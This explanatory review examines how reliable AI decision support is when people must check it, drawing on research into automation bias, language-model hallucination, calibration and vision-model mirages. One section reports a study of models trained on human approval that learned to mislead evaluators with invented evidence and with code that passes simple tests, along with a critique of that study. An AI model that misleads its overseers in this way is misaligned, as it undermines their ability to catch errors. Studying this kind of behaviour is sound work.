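# Reliability of AI decision support when people must check it under time pressure

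## What an operator does when checking an AI output

Decision support is software that recommends, classifies or summarises but leaves the decision to a person. Hospitals use it on scans, police forces on photographs and armed forces on intelligence. Many of the newer systems run on language models, which write text, or vision models, which interpret images. All these systems make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is an operator who receives the output, decides whether to act on it and is supposed to catch any errors before doing so. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires a version of this safeguard, human oversight, for high-risk systems.

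Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. If a clot has blocked an artery in the brain, a clot-dissolving drug can save tissue, but more tissue dies the longer treatment is delayed. If a vessel has burst instead, the same drug can kill the patient. Software analyses a CT scan of the head, marks no suspect regions and gives a 3% probability of bleeding. The doctor can accept that result and give the drug, or reject it and withhold the drug. She can also examine the images herself or call a radiologist, but either would delay the decision.

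### The steps of a check

An operator verifies an AI output by comparing it with evidence that does not come from that output. A doctor using an AI head-scan tool, for example, has to read the tool's claim, find independent evidence, compare the two and decide. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which also uses a head-scan tool as an example, treats this work as signal detection, in which people gather cues that something is wrong until they have enough to step in. The cues must be available, and the person must notice them, interpret them correctly and be able to intervene.

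The operator has to read the AI's claim carefully, because a 3% probability of bleeding is a different claim from "no bleeding". A scan without marks also makes a claim, though one that is easy to overlook, that there is nothing to mark. Longer outputs are harder to judge. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 members of the public judged answers that an AI had extracted from science news articles. They judged short facts, such as where a study took place, more accurately than lists and summaries.

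Without independent evidence, the operator has nothing to compare the claim with. If the doctor has only the score, she can judge whether 3% sounds plausible, but she learns nothing about this patient's brain by doing so. Asking the system to justify its score may not help either, because the justification comes from the same system.

Irons and colleagues measured what happens when people check one AI output against another. The researchers made 30% of the answers wrong. Some participants could open the full article, while others saw only an explanation by a language model. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from 2025, wrote both the answers and the explanations. The researchers told it to justify whatever answer it received, but told participants that "a different AI" would check the answer. The model sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations.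 People with the explanation accepted 86.5% of the answers, against 71.5% for people with the article. These averages imply that people with the explanation caught about 41% of the wrong answers, while people with the article caught about 74%. People with the explanation were just as confident and took an average of 25 seconds to make a correct judgement, against 46 with the article, so an operator with a deadline would probably prefer the explanation.

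People often don't check outside evidence even when it exists. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of showing people how uncertain a language model was. With one of these methods, participants searched the web in 34% of cases when the model was wrong and in 16% when it was right. In the baseline condition, they checked wrong answers no more often than right ones, to within statistical error.

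Operators seem to check evidence much more often when it is easy to reach. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people up to five minutes to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Both evidence documents were one click away in the same window, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. In earlier studies cited in the paper, the evidence was behind external links, and only 10 to 28% clicked. The 208 participants were paid and had no other task, so staff on a busy ward would probably check less often. A forwarded output may arrive with no evidence attached. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported that a false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship's cargo circulated across the US military in spring 2026.

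An operator can fail to compare an AI output correctly with the evidence even when the evidence on the screen is good. Gaube and colleagues list poor layout, too little viewing time and lapses of attention among the reasons people miss a cue, and prior beliefs among the reasons they misread one. The doctor may see a faint white patch on the scan but, having already read "3%", take it for an artefact.

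The operator then has to decide, and her decision has to be able to change the outcome. If a doctor doubts the output but has no authority to delay treatment, her check makes no difference. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) repeats an earlier list of what an effective overseer needs, which consists of causal power (being able to change the outcome), epistemic access (knowing enough to judge it), self-control (governing their own conduct) and fitting intentions (wanting the right thing). A deadline can prevent the operator from looking further. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, the evidence disappeared after five minutes, and participants had to choose based on what they remembered.

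### Four outcomes, counted

An output is correct or wrong, and the operator either accepts it or flags it as wrong, which gives four possible outcomes. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and 50 are wrong, a prevalence of 5%. The operator flags 60% of the wrong outputs (the hit rate) and 10% of the correct ones (the false-alarm rate).

| | Operator flags it | Operator accepts it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
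| Output is wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Output is right | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The operator catches 30 errors and misses 20. Only 30 of the 125 flags (24%) are justified, even though the operator catches most errors and seldom flags a correct output. This is because there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so even a low false-alarm rate produces more flags than the errors do. If each flag takes five minutes of further work, the operator spends almost eight hours on correct outputs.

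Checking still lowers the share of wrong outputs, from 5% before the check to 2.3% among those the operator accepts. Overall accuracy does not show this benefit, because the operator judges 885 of the 1,000 outputs correctly, while someone who accepted every output unread would score 950. Overall accuracy is similarly misleading in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. It was 81% with the model's explanation and 86% with the article, a difference too small to be statistically significant, although the shares of errors caught differed widely.

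The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. In the stroke case, accepting a false "no bleeding" result means giving a dangerous drug to a patient with a haemorrhage, while flagging a correct one delays a treatment that works better early. An operator can always catch more errors by flagging more outputs, so researchers distinguish between how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones (sensitivity, or d′) and how much evidence that person wants before flagging one (the criterion, c).

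### Calibration and automation bias

An operator who cannot check everything can use the system's stated confidence to choose what to check. This works only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the scan software is well calibrated, about three in every 100 scans that it scores at 3% contain a bleed. The doctor can then spend her limited time on scans with middling scores, though she cannot tell from a 3% score whether a particular patient has a bleed.

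People rely on an AI's stated confidence even when it is unrelated to accuracy. Warren and colleagues varied certainty separately from correctness, so that high-certainty verdicts were wrong as often as low-certainty ones. Participants used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. They also had the evidence available, which presumably helped, since they used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. An operator who goes by confidence alone cannot catch a confident error, which is a false output that carries no sign of doubt.

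Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence, or to miss problems it fails to flag. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita) defines it more loosely as over-reliance on an automated system, but the narrower definition is more useful here because it separates two errors. In a commission error, the operator acts on wrong advice. For example, the software marks a bleed that is not there, and the doctor withholds the drug. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the software misses a bleed, and the doctor gives the drug. Both errors belong in the table's cell for wrong outputs that the operator accepted, but omissions are harder to guard against because nothing on the screen prompts a check.

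The idea comes from aviation research in the 1990s by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their collaborators on how cockpit automation affected its users. In *Automation Bias*, they described the problem as using automated cues in place of vigilant searching for information. The clearest demonstration is an experiment in Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. When a gauge went into the red, the students had ten seconds to react.

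The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it, watching the same gauges and map, missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions. One student followed none of them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

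The right answer was on the same screen, and the students knew that the gauges and map were always accurate and the aid was not, so lack of evidence cannot explain these errors. The students also underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. The joystick task may have contributed, since *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such experiments, found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. In a second experiment, Skitka told some participants that they must verify every instruction, and added the word "Verify" to the instructions that others saw. Neither measure reduced commission errors. The aid still helped overall, as students with it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events and students without it to 84.

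Mosier and colleagues found problems related to those seen in students among professional pilots in simulated flights. Telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this comes from a post hoc analysis and may only mean that careful pilots feel responsible. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had never been there. An operator's sincere statement that the evidence agreed with the output is therefore weak proof that the operator checked.

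Medical researchers often use a narrower measure, the negative consultation, in which a person's correct judgement becomes wrong after wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate shown. The rate of negative consultations was about 7%, in line with the 6 to 11% found in earlier work across other specialties. This result is compatible with Skitka's much higher figure, since Skitka counted every wrong instruction that students followed, while Rosbach and colleagues counted only cases in which the expert had been right before seeing the AI's estimate.

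### Reliability of the model and operator together

The share of outputs that are both wrong and accepted equals the prevalence multiplied by one minus the hit rate. In the example of 1,000 outputs, that is 5% times 40%, or 2%. If a better model is wrong only 3% of the time, but its remaining errors are more plausible and the same operator catches only 30% of them, the share is 3% times 70%, or 2.1%. The model's error rate has fallen by two-fifths, but slightly more errors get through. Assessing how reliable the decisions are therefore requires both the model's error rate and the operator's hit rate, measured on the same task, and also the false-alarm rate if time is short.

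A person working with a model can also do worse than the model alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Doctors with access to it scored 76% and those without it 74%, with no detectable difference between the two groups. This is one trial with an old model, from 2023, and it is unclear from the scores whether the doctors rejected good advice or never asked for it. Sánchez also reviews a large Swedish trial of breast screening, in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. The software in that trial helped people find something in an image, whereas the doctors with GPT-4 had to reason their way to a diagnosis.

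## How language models come to state falsehoods with confidence

A language model writes by calculating how likely each possible next word is, picking one and repeating the process. In pretraining, developers train it to predict the next word across a huge body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, they adjust the base model to follow instructions and give useful answers. The finished model can still hallucinate, or produce plausible false statements. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it confidently gave three different dates, each as a bare day and month, and none was in the right season.

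### Why pretraining produces errors

The paper's explanation starts from the claim that writing without errors is at least as hard as judging whether text is valid. To write only valid text, a model must in effect be able to tell valid text from invalid for everything it might write, so a model that would fail at judging will also make errors when it writes.

To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. They then imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the source of the training data, and half are errors picked at random. A base model can take this test because it gives every text a probability. It counts as judging a text valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The bound is:

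> error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here, the error rate is the chance that the model writes an erroneous text, and the misclassification rate is the share of test items it classifies incorrectly.

The factor of two comes from the make-up of the test. Half of the test consists of errors, all equally likely, so each error appears with probability 1/(2|E|). If the model classifies an error as valid, it must have given that error a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, so it generates the error at least twice as often as the test contains it. The model can also classify a valid text as an error, by giving it too little probability. If the model gives the texts below the threshold the same total probability as they have in real text, the valid ones among them can hold only a little of it, so the rest must fall on errors.

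The two subtracted terms allow for the ways that last step can fall short. The first, |V|/|E|, is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A birthday question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. The second, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the share of real text they make up. It is a weak measure of calibration, and pretraining tends to make it small. If the model gave those texts too much or too little probability overall, scaling all their probabilities by one factor would improve its predictions, and pretraining favours any such improvement.

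The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors and that every text is either valid or not. The first assumption favors the model, since real training data contain falsehoods that it can repeat. For questions and answers, the proof also assumes that users ask the same mix of questions as the training data contain. This is unrealistic, and according to the paper, errors should be more common when the mix differs.

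### Facts that no pattern predicts

Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but nothing about a person predicts their birthday. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the base model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong.

Facts that appear only once in a model's training text indicate how many facts are missing from it, even though the model could memorise the one-offs themselves. This reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the items in a sample appear only once, about a fifth of the next items from the same source will be new. A calibrated model will state a birthday about as often as its training text did instead of abstaining, and if the person is new to the model, the date has a one in 365 chance of being right.

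The full theorem subtracts terms from the 20% that depend mainly on the number of training examples. With δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum is about 19% for a billion examples but only about 8% for a million, so 20% is a rounded figure for very large training sets.

Controlled simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) provide some experimental support for the bound. The hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line with the share of one-off facts, starting from about zero. Miao and Kearns also deliberately made models less calibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate. This fits the bound, which permits a low error rate when miscalibration (δ) is large.

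Many of the facts that operators need are like birthdays in that they can't be inferred from general knowledge. A model can't work out from medical literature which drug a particular patient took this morning, or from shipping records what a particular ship is carrying today. If the documents it receives don't include the fact, it can only guess or abstain.

Models also make errors unrelated to rare facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Language models handle text in chunks, such as "D/EEP/SEE/K", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word out and counted correctly, so better models can remove errors of this kind. Invented references are harder to explain. Most publications are mentioned in several places online, so facts that appear only once can't be the main cause. Kalai,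 Nachum and colleagues suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucination is inevitable for any model that a computer can run. Its proof lists all models and all inputs, then defines a "truth" that differs from the first model's output on the first input, from the second model's output on the second input, and so on, so that every model is wrong on at least one input. Kalai and colleagues hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a system that has a fixed database of answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. The two positions are compatible because the proof counts "I don't know" as a failure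 if the defined truth is something else. The proof also does not show how often a model will be wrong on the questions people actually ask, which is what matters to an operator.

### Why later training leaves errors in place

Post-training reduces hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues argue that some persists because of how developers measure progress. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns none, so a model with any chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer containing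 hallucinations.

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, and the *Nature* version gives 3.) A model that is 80% likely to be right then expects 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points from answering. At 70% it expects 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2 points and does better to abstain. The break-even point is 75%. Exams have long penalized wrong answers. The newer part of the proposal is telling the model the penalty, so that the same model can guess in a quiz and abstain in a hospital.

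The *Nature* version compares two OpenAI models from 2025, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The models received no instructions about scoring. The last column shows the published results with a penalty of 3 applied.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions, no penalty | Points per 100 questions, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
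| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −209.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −46.4 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models were instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower score had come from abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce errors. A model answers a question twice, judges whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in February 2026, this cut wrong answers from 28% to 9% of questions and right answers from 71% to 61%. With GPT-5, wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% and right answers from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check in both cases.

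Checking whether a model answers a question consistently can expose hallucinations because many of them are unstable. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) found that rewording a question often changes a model's answer even though its overall accuracy stays about the same, which suggests that many false answers are guesses rather than fixed misconceptions. The check will not catch a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

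The grading argument shows that guessing is the best policy under the usual scoring, but not how much of today's hallucination the scoring causes. To find that out, someone would have to train the same model under both scoring rules and compare the results, which neither version of the paper does.

### Internal probability and confident wording

When a model answers a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probability it gives each answer letter. For the base version of GPT-4, from 2023, these probabilities were well calibrated, meaning they closely matched how often the answers were correct. The match was weaker after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred outputs.

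The operator usually sees only a sentence, and its wording can be far more confident than the probability behind it. Suppose a model gives "30 September" a probability of 2% and every other date less. It may still state "30 September" without qualification, because that was the most likely date. Checking the probability of the whole sentence doesn't solve the problem, because the probability is split among the many ways to word the same claim. A true and well-supported sentence can therefore have a low probability.

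A model can also state its confidence in words, for example "90% sure", but this statement is itself generated text and may not match either the model's internal probability or its accuracy. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, scores such statements. Kalai and colleagues report that most models had calibration errors above 70% on it in mid-2025, when none answered even 30% of the questions correctly. Errors that large mean the models stated high confidence in answers that were mostly wrong. Calibration error differs from hallucination rate, however, because a model that always answers wrongly and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

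The February 2026 tests measured confidence by whether the models chose to answer or abstain. The researchers told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 the penalty for a wrong answer. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the model's answers were right, although its instructions had set 75% as the threshold for answering.

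Users seem to notice some of this. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026), 193 people put their own questions to language models and rated the answers on a scale from −1 to 1. The average ratings were 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for ease of checking sources and 0.09 for honesty of presentation. These are impressions from sessions designed to provoke hallucinations, and nobody checked whether the answers were true. None of these three measurements directly compares a model's wording with its internal probability.

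### Training on human approval

In post-training, people often rate a model's outputs. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict those ratings, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the raters miss errors, this process can favour errors that are easy to miss.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models that are now long out of date. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers to check the answers, giving them the full text and three minutes per question. They also hired ten students to check the programs, who had ten minutes and could run the code. They trained the story model twice, once with a reward model built for the task and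 once with a general one.

Training raised the share of outputs that people approved but hardly changed the share that were correct. On the stories, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% when training used the task-specific reward model, and from 47% to 70% when it used the general one. On the programs, it rose from 30% to 48%.

The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort doesn't explain the drop. The trained story model's wrong answers came with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The trained programming model produced code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests that people tried. Training had rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, a stand-in for the way people check programs.

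Later work cast doubt on whether ordinary training would do this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it had cut the stories so short during training that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models never saw the stories at all. The story model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could not reward it for doing so, so the main thing left for it to learn was how to sound right. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that limited information was part of a realistic evaluation.

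When Chandna and colleagues reran the general-reward version with a newer model and the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was exploiting the reward model. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the human study. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were also cut off, a milder form of the same fault.

Wen and colleagues' figures for what people accepted remain valid, but they are weak evidence about how standard training affects models and no evidence about models from 2026. They do show what can happen when the people or systems rewarding an answer can't see the evidence for it. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

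### How often current models are wrong

"Hallucination rate" means different things on different benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks difficult factual questions in fields that include health, law and software engineering, and reports three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions a model gets right. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, with no penalty for declining to answer. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right.

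In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy shows that it answered 12% of questions wrongly. The table shows the same calculation for two earlier leaders in accuracy, from the boards that Artificial Analysis published in spring and autumn 2026.

| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate |
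|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (spring 2026) | v1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (autumn 2026) | v1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2's hallucination rate of 57% means that it gave a wrong answer to a little over half of the 21% of questions it failed to get right. An operator instead needs to know what share of the answers they receive are wrong. Leaving partial answers aside, that is 12 out of 91, or about 13%. The share would probably be lower in most real work, because the benchmark consists of hard questions.

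The lowest hallucination rate in December was 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon. A low rate shows that a model abstains when it lacks the answer, which is valuable, but not that it can answer many questions. For example, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on the autumn board, at 1%.

Scores have risen quickly since Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, when the best models had net scores only slightly above zero. The top score was 33 by spring 2026 and 44 by autumn. The rise to 67 understates the improvement because the newer version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

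These scores measure what a model can recall, whereas summarising benchmarks measure how often summaries contain claims that the source document doesn't support. CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026*, a company blog post from mid-2026, gives rates of 9.3% for GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 on a summarising benchmark by the company Vectara. These figures are second-hand, and both models have since been superseded. Claude Opus 4.7 had a higher net score than GPT-5.5 on AA-Omniscience in the spring, 26 against 20, so a model's record on factual questions is a poor guide to how faithfully it summarises.

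### Where a false claim enters a report

Much decision support gives the model documents to work from. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step picks out passages that seem relevant and the model writes its answer from them. This reduces hallucination, but it adds places where a false claim can enter. The document may be wrong, or the search may return a passage about a different patient. Mohsin and colleagues add that the model's input can hold only a limited amount of text, the ranking of passages is noisy, and the answer may be only loosely tied to the passages. If the search finds nothing useful, a model that has learned to guess may write an answer anyway, much as a vision-language model can describe an image it was never given, which is called a mirage.

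A citation doesn't establish where a claim came from, because the cited document can be real and relevant without containing the claim. Müller and colleagues point out that a citation is easier to display than to verify, so it may raise trust more than it raises reliability.

Summarising removes some of the evidence that would expose an error. A doctor's note might read "possible penicillin allergy, patient unsure", and the summary might read "penicillin allergy". A model that then summarises that summary has no record of the doubt. Errors can also accumulate. If each round of summarising independently added an unsupported claim to 9.3% of reports, and later rounds removed none, about 18% of reports would contain one after two rounds.

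Automatic formatting can hide any remaining uncertainty. A report template may have boxes for cargo, destination and date. A model can fill one box with a guess and the next with a copied fact, and the two will look the same. There may be no room for "probably", and an empty box looks like unfinished work. A false report can then circulate like any other, as the one about a Chinese ship's cargo did. A reader who spots one false line can't tell from it whether the source, the search or the model was at fault, and so doesn't know which other lines to doubt.

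## How vision models report things that are not there

Many vision systems do not produce text. A classifier assigns an image to one category from a fixed list, and a detector also marks where an object is. Both usually attach a percentage to their output, which an operator will naturally read as the chance that the output is right.

### Where the percentage comes from

A classifier calculates a raw score for each category and then turns the scores into shares of 100% with the softmax formula:

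> confidence in a category = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all categories

Suppose a classifier gives an object in a security video a score of 6 for "gun", 2 for "phone" and 1 for "umbrella". Its confidence in "gun" is the exponential of that score divided by the sum of all three exponentials, which is about 403.4/(403.4 + 7.4 + 2.7), or 97.6%. If all three scores double, to 12, 4 and 2, the confidence rises to 99.96%, even though the categories are in the same order and there is no new evidence. The percentage therefore depends partly on the scale of the scores, which is a result of training.

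Training can make a network too confident. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident about them. In one of their networks, this late phase of training cut errors on new images from 29% to 27% but made the network's probabilities less accurate.

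To measure the mismatch, they used expected calibration error (ECE). The calculation groups outputs into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of outputs that were correct. It then averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

> ECE = sum over bins of (outputs in bin ÷ all outputs) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose 600 of 1,000 outputs fall in a bin with an average confidence of 95%, and 85% of them are correct. The other 400 fall in a second bin with an average confidence of 65%, and 60% of them are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or 8 percentage points.

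A 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories had an expected calibration error of 16.5%. Guo and colleagues cut this to 1.3% by dividing every score by a single number, the temperature, chosen using images held back from training. For example, a temperature of 2 turns scores of 12, 4 and 2 into 6, 2 and 1. The highest score stays the highest, so the classifier makes the same mistakes, but its confidence percentages match its accuracy more closely. These figures describe networks from 2017 and earlier, but the measure and the correction apply to any classifier that gives scores.

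A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not guarantee that a classifier's confidence scores help anyone find errors. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence for every image has an ECE of zero, but an operator can't use its scores to choose which images to check.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Softmax divides 100% among the listed categories, with no share for "none of these" unless the developer adds that category. Only the differences between scores matter, so scores of −10, −14 and −15 give the first category 97.6%, even if scores that low mean the object hardly resembles anything on the list. An object of a kind missing from the training data can therefore receive high confidence just by resembling one category somewhat more than the others.

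Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a stronger result for a common type of network. As an input moves away from the training data in almost any fixed direction, each score eventually changes at a constant rate. The gaps between the scores then keep growing, and the confidence approaches 100%. Dividing the scores by a temperature only scales the gaps by a constant factor, so it can't prevent this.

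The proof puts no limit on input values, so it doesn't directly cover images, whose pixel values are limited, but the same paper also reports experiments on images. A classifier trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles had an average confidence of 95% on new photographs of them, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 83% on random noise. Hein and colleagues then trained a version to spread its confidence evenly across the ten categories when given noise. Its average confidence fell to 10% on noise, the lowest possible, and to 26% on house numbers. On photographs of other animals and objects it was still 76%, so the remedy worked least well on inputs that looked like the training data.

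Recent medical classifiers can also report things that are not there. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested a classifier that judges whether a chest X-ray shows a given finding. It still answered "yes" to 84% of the questions when they replaced the X-rays with a photograph of a cat, and to 77% when they used noise instead. Three vision-language models in the same study never answered "yes" when shown the cat, and one of them, Google's Gemma 4 26B, usually replied that there was no chest in the picture.

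### Rare targets and false alarms

Even a detector that is seldom wrong can raise mostly false alarms if it looks for something rare. Suppose that one in 100,000 video clips shows a weapon, and that a detector catches every weapon but also raises an alarm on 0.1% of the clips without one. It will raise about 100 false alarms for each real weapon, or about 1,000 if weapons are ten times rarer. To get one false alarm per real weapon in the first case, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.001%.

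If an operator receives only the alerts, 99% of what they see is wrong, although only 0.1% of the detector's judgements are wrong. The school gun-detection alert discussed in the section on cases in policing, security and medicine was one such false alarm.

The detector's stated confidence may hide the problem. If a developer calibrated the detector on a test set where half the clips contain a weapon, 99.9% of its alerts on that set would be right. Its alerts in use would then carry about 99.9% confidence, though only 1% of them would be right. Guo and colleagues assume that the calibration images come from the same source as the images the classifier will later classify, and this test set breaks that assumption because weapons are far more common in it than in use.

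### Mirages

A vision-language model takes an image and text and writes an answer. Its encoder turns the image into numbers that a language model can process alongside the question. If the image is missing, the language model can still answer from the question alone, and that answer may describe an image that was never provided (a mirage).

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens with a test called Phantom-0. It has 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray, but includes no images. GPT-5 graded the answers, and an answer counted as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed doubt. The 2025 models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages for over 60% of the questions on average. When the researchers added an instruction to rely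 on the visual evidence, as evaluations commonly do, most models produced mirages for 90 to 100% of the questions.

The models gave detailed answers about images that did not exist. When asked to look for signs of a stroke in a missing brain scan, Gemini 3 Pro described a large bright area in the left half of the brain and concluded that the patient had an acute infarction, a stroke caused by a blocked artery. In the emergency department described earlier, that conclusion would favour giving the clot-dissolving drug. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

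Invented diagnoses tend towards serious disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times per kind, without supplying any images. "Normal" and refusals were among the most frequent answers, but more answers named a disease than fell into those two groups combined. Common diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompt stated that one image was attached, which raises mirage rates, so this experiment is better evidence of what mirages contain than of how often they occur.

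Models can also score well on image benchmarks without the images. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks with and without images, and the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average when the images were removed. On MicroVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without them, which is 71% of its original score. Part of the score without images is luck, since picking at random from five options would score 20%, or about a third of the model's score with the images. Much of the rest comes from clues in the wording of the questions. The researchers trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the images removed, and it beat both the leading vision-language models and radiologists on new questions from the same benchmark.

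*Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reports a similar result for everyday pictures. When noise replaced the image, models still averaged above 95% on ordinary questions but did much worse on questions about scenes that defy common sense. Operators most need the model to use the image when a scene is unusual, and high accuracy on ordinary scenes is weak evidence that it will.

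### Why a failed upload can go unnoticed

Hospitals and other organisations often connect a model to their own software, which sends it the image and a prepared question. If the image fails to upload, the software may send the question anyway, perhaps with a line saying that one file is attached. In tests by Asadi and colleagues, models detected missing images more often in consumer chat products than through the programming interfaces that such software uses. Adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question removed most of this advantage.

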